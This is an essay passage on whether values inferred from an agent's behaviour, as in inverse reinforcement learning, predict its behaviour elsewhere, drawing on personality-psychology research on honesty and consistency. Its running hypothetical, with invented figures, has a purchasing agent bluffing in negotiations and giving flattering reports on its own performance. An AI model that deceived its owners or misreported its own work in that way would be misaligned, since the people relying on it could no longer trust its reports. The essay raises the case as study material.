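# Do values inferred from behaviour in one situation predict behaviour in another? The evidence from personality psychology

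## The question and the terms it needs

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. An observer records the agent's choices in a task and looks for a reward function under which those choices make sense. A reward function is a rule that gives each act or outcome a number. Observers usually want the function they infer to hold in other tasks too. Personality psychologists have tested much the same expectation in people since the 1920s, by asking whether someone who is honest or sociable in one setting is also that way in another.

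Suppose a software agent buys parts for a manufacturer, and an observer watches it compare suppliers' quotes for a month. Some quotes contain errors that would cost the manufacturer money, such as a delivery charge that appears twice. The agent reports nearly all of these errors, including a few it had missed on first reading, and the observer concludes that it values honesty. The manufacturer then asks the agent to negotiate prices as well, where a bluff about a rival's offer could save money, and to write a monthly report on its own performance, where the truth may be unflattering. Will the agent be honest in those tasks too?

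### From behaviour to reward

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the technical problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Real agents are seldom optimal, so later methods add an explicit assumption about how rewards lead to choices. Skalse and Abate call this assumption the behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The observer uses the model to predict what an agent would do under each candidate reward, then keeps the reward whose predictions best match the observed behaviour.

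A candidate reward for the purchasing agent might be a weighted sum of truth-telling and money saved, with both weights adjustable. The search stops at the best weights, which make the simulated agent tell the truth as often, and save as much money, as the real one did. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe this stopping condition for weighted-sum rewards in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that connects the machine-learning work to a parallel tradition in economics.

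The commonest behavioural model is the softmax choice rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

Here *s* is the state the agent is in (a quote with an error lies in front of it) and *a* is an action it could take (report the error). *P(a | s)* is the probability that it takes that action in that state. *Q(s, a)* is the value of the action to the agent: the reward it brings at once plus the reward the agent can expect to collect afterwards, with later reward usually counting for less. The sum in the denominator runs over every action *a′* open to the agent in that state, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The positive number β sets how closely choice follows value. With β near zero the agent picks at random, and with a very large β it almost always takes the best action. (Rawat and Rust divide by a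 noise scale σ where this formula multiplies by β, and they keep the letter β for the discount on future reward.)

Suppose the agent reports nine errors in ten, and its only options are to report or to keep quiet. Under the rule, β times the difference in value between the two options is then the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If β is 1 and the observer attributes the whole difference to honesty, telling the truth is worth 2.2 to this agent. If that value carries over to a negotiation where a bluff would bring in money the agent values at 1, telling the truth is still worth 1.2 more than bluffing, and the rule predicts an honest answer 77% of the time. If the agent values the money at 3, telling the truth is worth 0.8 less than bluffing, and the prediction drops to 31%.

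So an agent can keep exactly the same values and behave very differently in two tasks. Transfer means that an inferred reward predicts behaviour in a task it wasn't fitted to. It requires the observer's numbers to still give the right probabilities in the new task, even if the agent acts differently there. They may not, if only because reporting these particular errors also saves money, and an agent that cared only about saving money would have left the same record.

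The randomness in the rule can be interpreted in two ways. Economists generally assume that the agent always takes its best option but sees things the observer cannot. Rawat and Rust point out that an early Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning treats departures from the best option as mistakes. The purchasing agent might let one error in ten pass by mistake, or because it knows that this supplier corrects its own invoices. The formula is much the same under both interpretations, but they give different reasons for expecting the noise to reappear in a new task.

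Ng and Russell considered the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) gives the usual argument for expecting a reward inferred in one situation to apply in another: a learner that has worked out the demonstrator's goal is more likely to cope with a new scenario than one that merely imitates the demonstrated actions. For example, a program that had inferred how much the purchasing agent valued honesty could at least make a prediction about a negotiation, while one that had copied the agent's handling of quotes would have no basis for one.

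Rawat and Rust describe two applications that rest on this idea. One team of economists estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under Denmark's very high tax on new cars, then used them to calculate what the same people would do under tax rates that the country had hardly ever tried. Google fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes, which improved its measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. These are serious uses of inferred rewards, but both apply them to the kind of choice they were inferred from, whether of cars or of routes. Predicting an agent's candour about itself from how it handles quotes is a larger extrapolation, and success in these two cases is little evidence that it would work.

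### Values, and what can pass for them

"Reward" has two senses that are easily confused. In reinforcement learning, it is a score that developers set and that training pushes the agent's behaviour to increase. The inferred reward is the function an observer infers as the best explanation of the agent's choices under an assumed behavioural model. The two can differ. A developer may have scored the purchasing agent only on money saved, yet a reward function that gives weight to honesty may explain its choices better.

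A value is what an agent treats as worth bringing about. Psychologists often add to this definition. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), which summarizes how researchers use the concept, says that values "transcend specific actions and situations". It gives the example of honesty, which is relevant at work or in school, in business and politics, and with family, friends or strangers. On that definition, if what the observer found in the purchasing agent does not extend to negotiation, it is not a value. But whether it extends that far should be settled by evidence, not by definition, so the first definition is more useful. It allows that an agent may value honesty about quotes and nothing wider.

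A trait is a lasting difference between agents in how they tend to behave. If every purchasing agent reported nine out of ten errors in quotes, honesty about quotes would not be a trait among them, however much each of them valued it. Traits also include much that has nothing to do with goals, such as how fast someone talks.

Differences in skill or habit can look like differences in values. An agent with poor arithmetic will miss double charges that it would have reported had it noticed them, and an observer who ignores this will underrate its honesty. A habit is a response that a familiar cue triggers whether or not the response achieves anything. An agent that has processed thousands of invoices in one format may flag any mismatch between two columns, and would keep doing so even if nobody read the flags. Beliefs also affect behaviour, since the agent may report errors only because it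 expects an audit.

An observer can sometimes separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Simpler sums should help an agent that lacks skill. An unfamiliar layout should disrupt one that acts from habit, and credible news that the audits have ended should change the behaviour of one that fears them. If an agent reports errors through all of these changes, that is better evidence of a value than a month of ordinary quotes.

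### What a correlation says about who does what

Psychologists measure this kind of predictability with the correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 when a high score on one measure does not help predict the score on another, and 1 when the two scores rise together in a straight line. The values in between are hard to picture, and much of the argument about consistency has been about whether a given correlation is large or small.

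A correlation, *r*, can be expressed as a probability. Suppose we pick two agents at random and note which one reports more errors in quotes. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, the chance that the same agent is also the more honest one in negotiation is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, according to *CL*, a teaching note on effect sizes from East Carolina University.

| Correlation between the two tasks | Chance that the more honest agent in one is the more honest in the other |
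|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 80% |

At a correlation of 0.1, the record with quotes is barely better than a coin toss. A manufacturer that used the record to choose a negotiator from each pair would choose wrongly four times in ten at 0.3, and once in five even at 0.8. *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) shows that the same percentages give the chance that an agent above average on one measure is above average on the other.

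The correlation also determines how far an extreme score in one situation predicts an extreme score in another. If an agent is two standard deviations above average in reporting errors, roughly the top 2%, the best guess for its honesty in negotiation is 0.2 standard deviations above average at a correlation of 0.1, 0.6 at 0.3, and 1.6 at 0.8. At the two lower correlations, an outstanding record in one task predicts a fairly ordinary one in the other.

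Other conversions give higher figures. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter by the psychologist David Funder (W. W. Norton), equates a correlation of 0.40 with 70% accuracy, where the formula above gives 63%. Funder uses the binomial effect size display, which treats each measure as a yes-or-no variable that splits the population in half. Thompson and Schumacker (1997) found that this display badly distorts effect size when the success rate is far from 50%. The lower figure is therefore safer for honesty, which most agents may show most of the time.

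### Three ways of staying the same

"Consistent" can mean several things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another. Temporal stability is the degree to which agents keep their rank order when the same situation recurs. Cross-situational consistency is the degree to which they keep it from one kind of situation to another. Sameness of absolute level is the degree to which agents do as much of something in one situation as in another, regardless of their rank order. Funder uses talkativeness as an example. Almost everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative guest at the party will probably also be the most talkative person in the queue.

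Suppose the manufacturer runs five purchasing agents and counts how often each tells the whole truth when it has the chance. The figures are invented.

| Agent | Quotes, March | Quotes, June | Negotiation | Own performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 96% | 55% | 75% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| C | 85% | 84% | 45% | 90% |
| D | 80% | 81% | 40% | 85% |
| E | 75% | 74% | 35% | 80% |
| Average | 85% | 85% | 45% | 85% |

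The agents' scores hardly change from March to June, so temporal stability is close to perfect. Every agent scores 40 points lower for honesty in negotiation than it did for quotes in March, but their ranking is the same and the correlation between the two columns is 1. You could therefore pick the most honest negotiator from the March scores, but if you expected agent A to be honest in negotiation because it was honest about quotes, you would be wrong nearly half the time.

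The agents' reports on their own performance show the reverse pattern. The average is the same 85% as for quotes, but agent A has dropped from first place to last, which is enough to bring the correlation with the March column to exactly zero. A manufacturer that looked only at averages would miss this change. For these reports, it can't use the record with quotes to judge which agent to believe.

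Behaviour can be predictable even when the correlation is low. If all five agents told the truth 99% of the time in every task, the tiny differences between them would be mostly chance, and their order in one task might be unrelated to their order in the next. The correlation could then be low even though each agent's honesty carried over almost perfectly, because a correlation measures only differences between agents.

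An agent can also be consistent in a way that doesn't depend on comparing it with other agents. *Stick to your role!*, a study of the values that language models express, distinguishes whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does from whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence. The answer to the second question depends only on Jack. For the purchasing agent, the second question is whether it values truth more than money in every job. This is closer to what an inferred reward describes than a ranking of agents is.

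### Three views

Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* started a dispute over how much of this consistency to expect, and psychologists have divided into three broad groups.

If values are broad dispositions, agents differ in lasting tendencies that show across most of what they do. An agent that reports more errors than other agents would then also tend to bluff less and describe its own work more frankly.

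Lumen Learning's *Personality Traits* summarises the situationist view as the claim that specific situational factors primarily determine behaviour. On this view, an observer trying to predict the negotiation should study what negotiation rewards, and will learn little from the agent's record with quotes.

On the if-then view, which Mischel later developed with Yuichi Shoda, each agent has its own lasting pattern of behaving differently in different situations. Agent A might keep reporting errors and flattering itself for months, and an observer who had watched it do both could predict both.

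## The view that values are broad dispositions

The American psychologist Gordon Allport gave this view its classic form in *Personality: A Psychological Interpretation* (1937). In Allport's account, a trait makes different situations equivalent for the person who has it, and the person responds to them with acts that may look nothing alike but serve the same purpose. For example, an honest purchasing agent would treat a double delivery charge, a chance to bluff in a negotiation and a bad month's figures all as occasions for telling the truth. Because telling the truth takes a different form in each task, an observer who looked for the same act would miss the consistency.

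Allport saw personality as a cause of behaviour as well as a description of it. His 1961 definition, quoted in the editorial *Dynamic Personality Science*, places personality in "psychophysical systems" within the individual that determine characteristic behaviour and thought. If something inside the agent makes it honest about quotes, and that same thing is present when it negotiates, then watching it handle quotes for a month should help predict how it negotiates.

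Observers can't easily tell which situations an agent treats as equivalent. Many people who would never falsify an invoice see bluffing about price as a normal part of negotiating. Such a person could have a broad disposition whose boundaries don't match what observers mean by "honesty".

### Why a goal should carry over

Machine-learning researchers have their own reason to expect values to be broad. Ng and Russell claimed that the reward function is the most transferable definition of a task. The sentence quoted in The Gradient makes clear that they were comparing it with the policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state.

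Suppose a delivery robot has to reach the post room in a building with a hundred rooms. A policy needs a hundred directions, one for each room, while the reward function can be a single positive number attached to the post room. If someone locks a door, some of the directions will send the robot into it, but a robot that has the reward function and an up-to-date map can plan another route. A robot with different wheels could also use the same reward function, though it would need different motor commands.

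This is a good argument, but it applies only within a single task. It shows that when an agent wants the same thing in altered surroundings, the reward describes the agent better than a list of its moves does. To get from quotes to negotiation, the observer must also assume that the agent has the same reward function in both. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) seem right to call the transferability of reward a "presupposition" of inverse reinforcement learning.

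Psychologists who study values also define them as broad. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines values as "desirable, trans-situational goals" that vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Schwartz (2022) uses this breadth to distinguish values from norms and attitudes, which usually concern particular actions, objects or situations.

Schwartz's theory arranges ten basic values, including achievement, benevolence, security and tradition, in a circle. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, while opposite ones tend to conflict. Seeking success for oneself, for instance, often gets in the way of helping others. Each person ranks the ten by importance, and defenders of broad values can use this ranking to explain why behaviour varies. Someone who puts achievement above benevolence may help a colleague generously in a quiet week but refuse when both want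 the same promotion. The ranking stays the same, but the two values conflict only when the promotion is at stake. Similarly, an inferred reward with fixed weights on truth and money can produce different behaviour in different situations.

Schwartz's definition of values, like the European Social Survey's, assumes that values hold across situations, which is the claim to be tested. No observation could count against a claim that is true by definition. The usual way of measuring values can't test it either. Researchers ask people how important a goal is in their lives generally, so they cannot detect a goal that someone holds at work but not at home.

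Schwartz's evidence bears on other claims. Samples from 67 nations support the circular pattern of compatible and conflicting values. Among more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, those who gave more weight to conformity and tradition were less inclined to agree that gay people should be free to live as they wish. So abstract priorities predict opinions on a concrete question, but both measures are survey answers, which don't show how well stated values predict conduct.

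### How strong dispositions are

Mischel argued in 1968 that correlations between personality and behaviour seldom exceed about 0.30, a limit that Richard Nisbett later raised to 0.40. Critics of traits concluded that traits predict very little and that situations must account for whatever traits leave unexplained. Roberts, Kuncel and colleagues set out to rebut both conclusions in *The Power of Personality* (2007).

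David Funder and Daniel Ozer tested the claim about situations in 1983. They went back to famous experiments in which a change in the situation had altered people's behaviour, and converted each effect into a correlation. Funder gives the results in the textbook chapter from W. W. Norton:

| What differed between situations | What the experimenters measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for saying something untrue | Change of attitude | −0.36 |
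| Being in a hurry | Helping | −0.39 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping | −0.38 |
| Isolation of the victim | Obedience | 0.42 |
| Closeness of the authority figure | Obedience | 0.36 |

A minus sign means that as one variable rose, the other tended to fall, so people in a hurry helped less. The last two rows come from Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give what they believed were painful electric shocks. The correlations in these studies, which psychologists often cite as proof of how powerful situations are, are about as large as the trait correlations that critics had dismissed as too small. Ordinary situational effects are smaller. A large review that Funder cites put the typical effect in social psychology at 0.21, with about two-thirds of experiments between 0.06 and 0.36.

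The comparison shows that variation in behaviour that traits don't explain isn't necessarily due to situations. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for 16% of the variation, whether the cause is a trait or a situation. The comparison is weaker evidence that traits and situations matter equally in general, because the size of an experimental effect depends on how much the experimenters changed the situation. It also doesn't make predictions of behaviour more accurate.

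Defenders also have a mathematical reason for not expecting high correlations. Ahadi and Diener (1989) simulated behaviours that several traits determined jointly, and Strube, in *Multiple Determinants and Effect Size*, showed how to derive their results exactly. Suppose that three traits completely determine each of two behaviours, and that the behaviours have one trait in common:

$$B_1 = T_1 + T_2 + T_3 \qquad\qquad B_2 = T_1 + T_4 + T_5$$

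If the five traits are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each behaviour has three units of variance, one of which the two behaviours share. The two behaviours therefore correlate at 1/3, and the shared trait correlates with each behaviour at 1/√3, or about 0.58.

For the purchasing agents, *T₁* might be honesty. Reporting errors could also depend on attention to detail and thrift, while candour in negotiation could also depend on patience and eagerness to win. Honesty would then operate at full strength in both tasks, but the record with quotes would still identify the more candid of two negotiators only 61% of the time. A low correlation between two tasks therefore does not show that a value has failed to carry over, which counts in favour of broad dispositions. But to predict the negotiation well, the observer would also have to know about patience and eagerness to win, and a month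 of quotes may reveal neither.

### What traits predict over a lifetime

If a disposition is broad, small effects in many situations should add up. Roberts and colleagues looked for this in studies that measured personality and then followed the participants, often for decades. They compared traits with two predictors that most researchers take seriously, socioeconomic status and cognitive ability. The table gives the average strength of each association, ignoring its direction.

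| Outcome | Socioeconomic status | Cognitive ability | Personality traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier death | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| Divorce | 0.05 | too few studies | 0.13 to 0.18 |
| Success at work | 0.09 (parental income 0.14) | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The figures for death and divorce are correlations, while those for work are standardized regression weights, which measure what a predictor adds after allowing for other predictors. Conscientiousness had the strongest link with survival. The strongest predictors of divorce were neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions) and low agreeableness.

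None of these numbers is large, but small effects can matter. Roberts and colleagues cite a trial in which aspirin prevented 85 heart attacks, although the correlation between taking it and avoiding a heart attack was only 0.03. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, still found effect sizes "underappreciated and often misinterpreted".

Two of the studies in the review come closer to testing transfer between situations. In one, researchers followed young adults through successive relationships and found that people prone to negative emotion had the same kinds of experiences with different partners. In the other, teachers rated 123 five-year-olds on conduct that included not lying or cheating. The ratings predicted income at 27 with a weight of 0.23, after the researchers allowed for IQ, education and several other factors. But the ratings also covered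 swearing, and the study measured later income, not later honesty. It shows that some lasting difference among the children mattered for their income, but it doesn't show that the honest children stayed honest.

The life-outcome evidence has other limits. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that many of the personality studies used unrepresentative samples, and they do not assume that the traits caused the outcomes. Stankov (2023), in *Intelligence, Personality, and the Prediction of Life Outcomes*, goes further and sees little support for using the five standard personality traits to predict such outcomes. People also choose many of their situations. Extraverts may prefer sociable jobs, and people tend to do better in jobs that suit them. Some of a trait's effect on a career therefore comes from choosing suitable surroundings, which a software agent cannot do if it takes whatever task its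 owner assigns.

Most of this evidence concerns traits, so it may overstate how broad values are. Roberts and colleagues treat values as a separate domain of personality, only modestly correlated with traits. According to Funder, expressive behaviour, such as how loudly someone talks or how much they gesture, is likely to be consistent across situations, while goal-directed behaviour, such as trying to impress someone, is more likely to depend on the situation. This is more awkward for the broad view, because people's values appear mainly in goal-directed behaviour.

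### Changeable behaviour around a stable average

William Fleeson, a psychologist at Wake Forest University, developed a way to use the same data to measure both how consistent and how changeable a person is. Participants carry a small device for a few weeks and, several times a day, rate their current behaviour for extraversion and four other broad traits on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person's ratings for a trait form a density distribution, which shows how often they acted at each level. Its centre is the person's average, and its width shows how much their behaviour varies.

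*Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) reports that a typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages differed from each other. It varied as much as the person's emotions did. Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher later found, in work reviewed in *How Stable, Really?*, that the typical individual "routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states", so even introverts are sometimes talkative.

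Fleeson found that people's average behaviour hardly changed from one week to another, with a correlation typically around 0.9 between the averages. Fleeson concluded that the situationists were right about what people do at a given moment and the trait psychologists were right about how people act on average.

Two doubts remained. People might have stable averages only because they live in stable surroundings. And since they had rated themselves, the variability might be mostly in how they saw their behaviour rather than in the behaviour itself. Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait enactments as density distributions*, addressed both doubts by bringing 97 people into a laboratory for 20 one-hour sessions, where 183 observers rated their behaviour. Because the researchers controlled the surroundings, differences between people's daily lives could not produce the consistency. The features of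 each person's distribution were still highly consistent, with correlations of about 0.80, and most of the variation the observers recorded was still within individuals.

This is the best evidence here that something about people stays stable across situations. But it concerns averages and other features of whole distributions, each based on many hours of behaviour. An observer who has seen an agent do only one kind of work has much narrower evidence.

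In the more recent *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, lasting differences between people accounted for 48% (extraversion) to 58% (agreeableness) of the variation in momentary behaviour in daily life. That share is roughly the correlation we would expect between two random moments from each person's record. By the conversion used earlier, if one of two people is more agreeable at one random moment, there is about a 70% chance that the same person is more agreeable at another. That is well above the 50% expected by chance, but both moments may come from similar situations, such as two breakfasts with the same family.

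A distribution describes behaviour without explaining it. *Whole trait theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) therefore divides a trait into two parts. The descriptive part is the density distribution, and the explanatory part is the mental processes that produce it, such as goals, beliefs and ways of interpreting a situation. Values belong to the explanatory part. Two purchasing agents could have identical distributions of honest behaviour, one because it values the truth and the other because it expects an audit.

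### The trouble with a single act

The main objection to the broad view is that average behaviour can be stable and still predict any one act poorly. Suppose that each month a purchasing agent is honest in all 80 of its decisions about quotes but in only half of its 20 negotiations. Its average is 90% every month, but an observer who expected it to be honest in 90% of negotiations would be far too optimistic. Even an observer who knew the true figure was 50% could not tell from it in which negotiations the agent would be dishonest.

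Even defenders of traits disagree about how much consistency their evidence implies. Funder expects the most talkative guest at a party to be the most talkative person in a queue as well. Fleeson, citing the correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 that Mischel reviewed, thinks the most talkative people at a party are not likely to be the most talkative in a seminar. Fleeson is right at those correlations, because the more talkative of two people in one situation would also be the more talkative in the other only about six times in ten. In a room of twenty, the chance that the same person talks most both times is well below half. Funder's prediction needs a much higher correlation. Talkativeness may be that consistent because it is an expressive behaviour, but honesty may not be.

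Funder replies that the objection misunderstands the purpose of traits. People who call someone friendly or conscientious are usually predicting how that person will behave over time rather than in a single moment, and this is what matters in choosing a flatmate or an employee. Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that single acts vary around a person's average, and that this variation tends to cancel out over many acts.

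The reply is sound for a manufacturer that wants to know which agent will report more errors over the coming year, provided the work stays the same. It is much weaker if a single lie in a negotiation could lose the manufacturer its main supplier. It also fails if the mix of work changes. If the agent with the 90% average starts negotiating full time, its average will fall to 50%, even though it behaves in negotiations as it always has.

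## The view that behaviour belongs mostly to the situation

Situationists think an agent's behaviour in one task mostly reflects the task, and that most other agents would have behaved similarly. So they would not be surprised by an agent that is honest about quotes and dishonest in half its negotiations. Their oldest evidence, which is about honesty, predates Mischel's book by forty years.

### Tests of honesty in schoolchildren

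In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested about 11,000 American schoolchildren, aged 8 to 16, for cheating, lying and stealing. The children didn't know their honesty was being tested. In one kind of test they answered ordinary school questions, and the researchers secretly copied their answers before returning the papers with a key so the children could mark their own work. Changed answers were a sign of cheating. In another kind, children were supposed to keep their eyes closed during tasks that were nearly impossible without looking, such as putting pencil marks inside small circles, so a high score meant that the child had peeped. Children also had chances to cheat in athletic contests, at party games and on work they took home. To test for stealing, the researchers left a coin in a box of puzzles and checked whether it came back. To test for lying, they asked children whether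 they had cheated earlier.

Children who returned the coin were only slightly more likely than the others to mark their papers fairly, though they should have done both if honesty were one broad disposition. Correlations between tests averaged about 0.2, so the more honest of two children on one test was also the more honest on another about 56% of the time. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not an "inner entity" but "a function of the situation". The philosopher John Doris quotes both phrases in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Lack of Character*.

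Roger Burton reanalysed the data in 1963, keeping only the more reliable tests, and found a general component that accounted for more than a third of the variation in the scores. This is close to being the original result in another form, because weak correlations between tests can produce a component of about that size. If six tests have one unit of variance each and every pair correlates at 0.2, the largest component they share has 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2 units out of 6, which is a third. Six unrelated tests would give a sixth. Burton thought the children brought some general tendency to the tests, but agreed with Hartshorne and May that children could not be sorted into the honest and the dishonest. The reanalysis also found higher correlations between tests that resembled each other, so a child's behaviour on one test predicted their response to a similar temptation better than to a different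 one.

The figure for sociability was even lower. In 1929 Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, based on daily records of behaviour such as how much each boy talked at meals. The average correlation across situations was about 0.14. Mischel (2004) reports in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* that the result shocked Newcomb, who eventually left the study of personality for social psychology.

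### What Mischel did and did not deny

Mischel argued in 1968 that psychologists who believed in broad traits were assuming that people behave consistently across situations, and that nobody had shown this after decades of research. Krahé (1990), in *Situation cognition and coherence in personality*, quotes the verdict that "highly generalized behavior consistencies have not been demonstrated", with intelligence as a possible exception.

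The famous ceiling of 0.30 comes from a different kind of comparison, in which researchers used a questionnaire to predict anything other than another questionnaire. Mischel coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that they kept finding. The ceiling was a summary of results up to then, not a theoretical limit. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, adds that Mischel knew questionnaires often correlate much more strongly with each other, and had remarked on how little behavioural evidence there was.

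The ceiling would matter to a manufacturer that relied on its agent's description of its own values. An observer who infers values from behaviour needs instead the correlation between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another, which was 0.2 or less in the two early studies.

In the 1968 book, Mischel acknowledges "vast individual differences" that come from experience and genetic make-up. He also accepts that people's lives are fairly regular, which situationists attribute partly to how often people meet the same circumstances. Many readers missed this. In the 2004 retrospect, Mischel recalls hearing from a student about a licensing examination on which "Mischel" was the correct answer to the question of which psychologist does not believe in personality.

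Mischel stood by the book's criticism of broad traits, which it had called "excessively crude". But Mischel says the book's main message is that psychologists must include the situation in how they define and measure personality. This claim is weaker than the one situationists often draw from the book, and it allows that people may differ in lasting ways that a correlation across situations doesn't detect.

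### The hurried seminarians

Correlations like these show that people's rank order is unstable, but they don't show what changes people's behaviour, so situationists turn to experiments. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Some were to speak about jobs for seminary graduates, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured man after two religious figures have passed him by. Before each student left, an experimenter told him that he was late, just on time or a few minutes early. The experimenters had arranged for each student to pass a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

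Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who were just on time and 10% of those who were late. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lack of Character*, a review of Doris's book, finds it troubling that something so trivial could decide whether people give help that would require little sacrifice. *Moral Character and Social Science Research* (2003) reports that lateness, not the students' moral and religious views, was the one main influence on helping.

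Only forty students took part, however, and the 63% and the 10% were five students out of eight and one out of ten. The experiment could easily have missed a real influence other than hurry. Among students who were about to speak on the parable, 53% offered help, against 29% of the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, but in so small a sample, that is weak evidence that the parable had no effect.

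An experiment that observes each person in only one situation cannot show how consistently people behave across situations. Darley and Batson saw each student once, either hurried or not, so they could not know whether the students who stopped when they had time would also have been the most likely to stop when they were late.

### How the small-cue studies have fared

An even more trivial cue seemed to have an even larger effect in a 1972 study by Alice Isen and Paula Levin. They left a dime in the coin return of a public telephone for some callers to find, and a woman then dropped a folder of papers in front of each caller. Fourteen of the 16 people who had found a dime helped her pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who had not. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris, 1998) opens with this study.

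This result has not held up well. Blevins and Murphy repeated the study in 1974, and Weyant and Clark did so in 1977, and neither pair found that the dime made people more helpful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) acknowledges the problem but adds that many other studies have found a similar effect of mood on helping. It seems likely that good moods make people somewhat more helpful, and unlikely that a dime takes them from 4% to 88%. (Researchers have since tried small cues on language models, a subject for "Whether AI models behave alike across tasks".)

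Evidence on bystanders is mixed. In a 1969 experiment, people heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with only 7% of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise. Philpot and colleagues later studied 219 street-camera recordings of real conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander stepped in 91% of the time. But on average about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four stepped in, so most bystanders did nothing.

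Strong situations can make people behave almost identically. In one version of Milgram's experiment, 65% of participants went on to the highest shock. In another, two authority figures gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, and participants stopped there or one step later. When everyone stops at about the same point, traits can't predict differences in behaviour. A month of an agent's quotes could be similarly uninformative about its traits if reporting errors is so plainly its job that nearly any agent would do it.

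### No character, or only local character

Philosophers took up this research around 2000, because many theories of virtue since Aristotle have assumed that a good person behaves well across different circumstances. Gilbert Harman drew the most radical conclusion in 1999, suggesting that there may be "no ordinary character traits of the sort people think there are" (quoted in Kupperman, *The Indispensability of Character*). When people see someone act, they overlook the circumstances and credit the person with a trait, and Harman (2009) maintains in *Skepticism about Character Traits* that such judgements tend to be inaccurate. An observer who watches the purchasing agent for a month and concludes that it "values honesty" may be making the same mistake.

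Harman's conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Correlations of 0.14 and 0.2 are low, but they should average about zero if people had no lasting differences of the relevant kind. Harman later qualified the claim.

Doris makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend. Doris holds that someone has a trait only if they show the matching behaviour with a probability well above chance, including in situations that discourage it, and argues that most people fail this test for broad traits such as honesty and compassion. They may still have "local" traits, which are stable but confined to a narrow kind of situation. Metapsychology's review of *Lack of Character* gives the examples of honesty about returning excess change and honesty on tax returns. A person could have either without the other. Similarly, a purchasing agent could be dependably honest about quotes and dependably dishonest in negotiation,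 and neither pattern would be an exception to its real character.

Local traits fit the schoolchildren's behaviour well, but it is hard to know how local those traits are. Doris allows that someone may reliably help in one situation and reliably fail to help in a surprisingly similar one. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that his book never satisfactorily explains what counts as one situation. If the agent is honest about quotes from familiar suppliers, we cannot tell beforehand whether the same trait covers a quote from a new supplier.

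Funder makes the related complaint that narrowing a trait to specific situations improves its predictions but makes it explain less. Suppose we describe Mary as dominant at work but not at home, then add that at home she decides how to spend money but not what to have for dinner. If we keep refining the description, Funder argues, the trait eventually just repeats the observation, and we end up saying that Mary dominates business meetings because she tends to dominate business meetings. Likewise, an inferred reward that applied only to the task it came from would predict behaviour in that task accurately without explaining it.

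### Do the replies succeed?

Epstein defended traits by arguing that single acts vary around a person's average. A child may leave a wrong answer unchanged because he is honest or because he didn't notice the mistake, and chance of this kind lowers correlations. If half the variance in each of two tests is noise, a correlation of 0.2 between the scores implies one of 0.4 between the underlying tendencies. The 0.2 would then understate how consistent people are. But even 0.4 is far below the consistency that most people expect of honesty, and an observer who has seen only a few acts can't average out the noise.

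The other standard reply is that a situation can change everyone's behaviour without changing how people rank relative to one another, as negotiation did in the invented table of five purchasing agents. Hurry made seminarians much less helpful on average, but those who were usually the most helpful may still have been more helpful than the rest.

This reply answers the argument from the experiments but not the one from Hartshorne and May, because their correlations already measure rank order. It also doesn't help a manufacturer that has only one agent and needs to know whether that agent will lie.

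Some philosophers question whether the experiments test the right thing. Gopal Sreenivasan argues in *Errors about errors* (2002) that the situations were inadequate tests of character traits. For instance, a child who keeps a coin he finds in a puzzle box may not regard it as stealing. The hurried seminarians had people waiting for them, so some who walked on may have been keeping a promise rather than failing to care. These explanations are plausible, but if the same values can lead a student to stop or to walk on, depending on what he thinks he owes to whom, then seeing him stop once is still a weak basis for predicting what he will do next time.

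The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that very few psychologists today would accept the claims that situationists made in the 1960s and 1970s. Funder and Ozer's comparison showed that situations do not generally have larger effects than traits. The low correlations between different tests of honesty are harder to dismiss, and they are the part of the situationist case that matters most to whether values inferred in one situation predict behaviour in another.

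### When the inferred reward describes the task

The situationist view has a simple translation into the softmax rule from the first section. With β set to 1, and a choice only between honesty and dishonesty, the rule becomes

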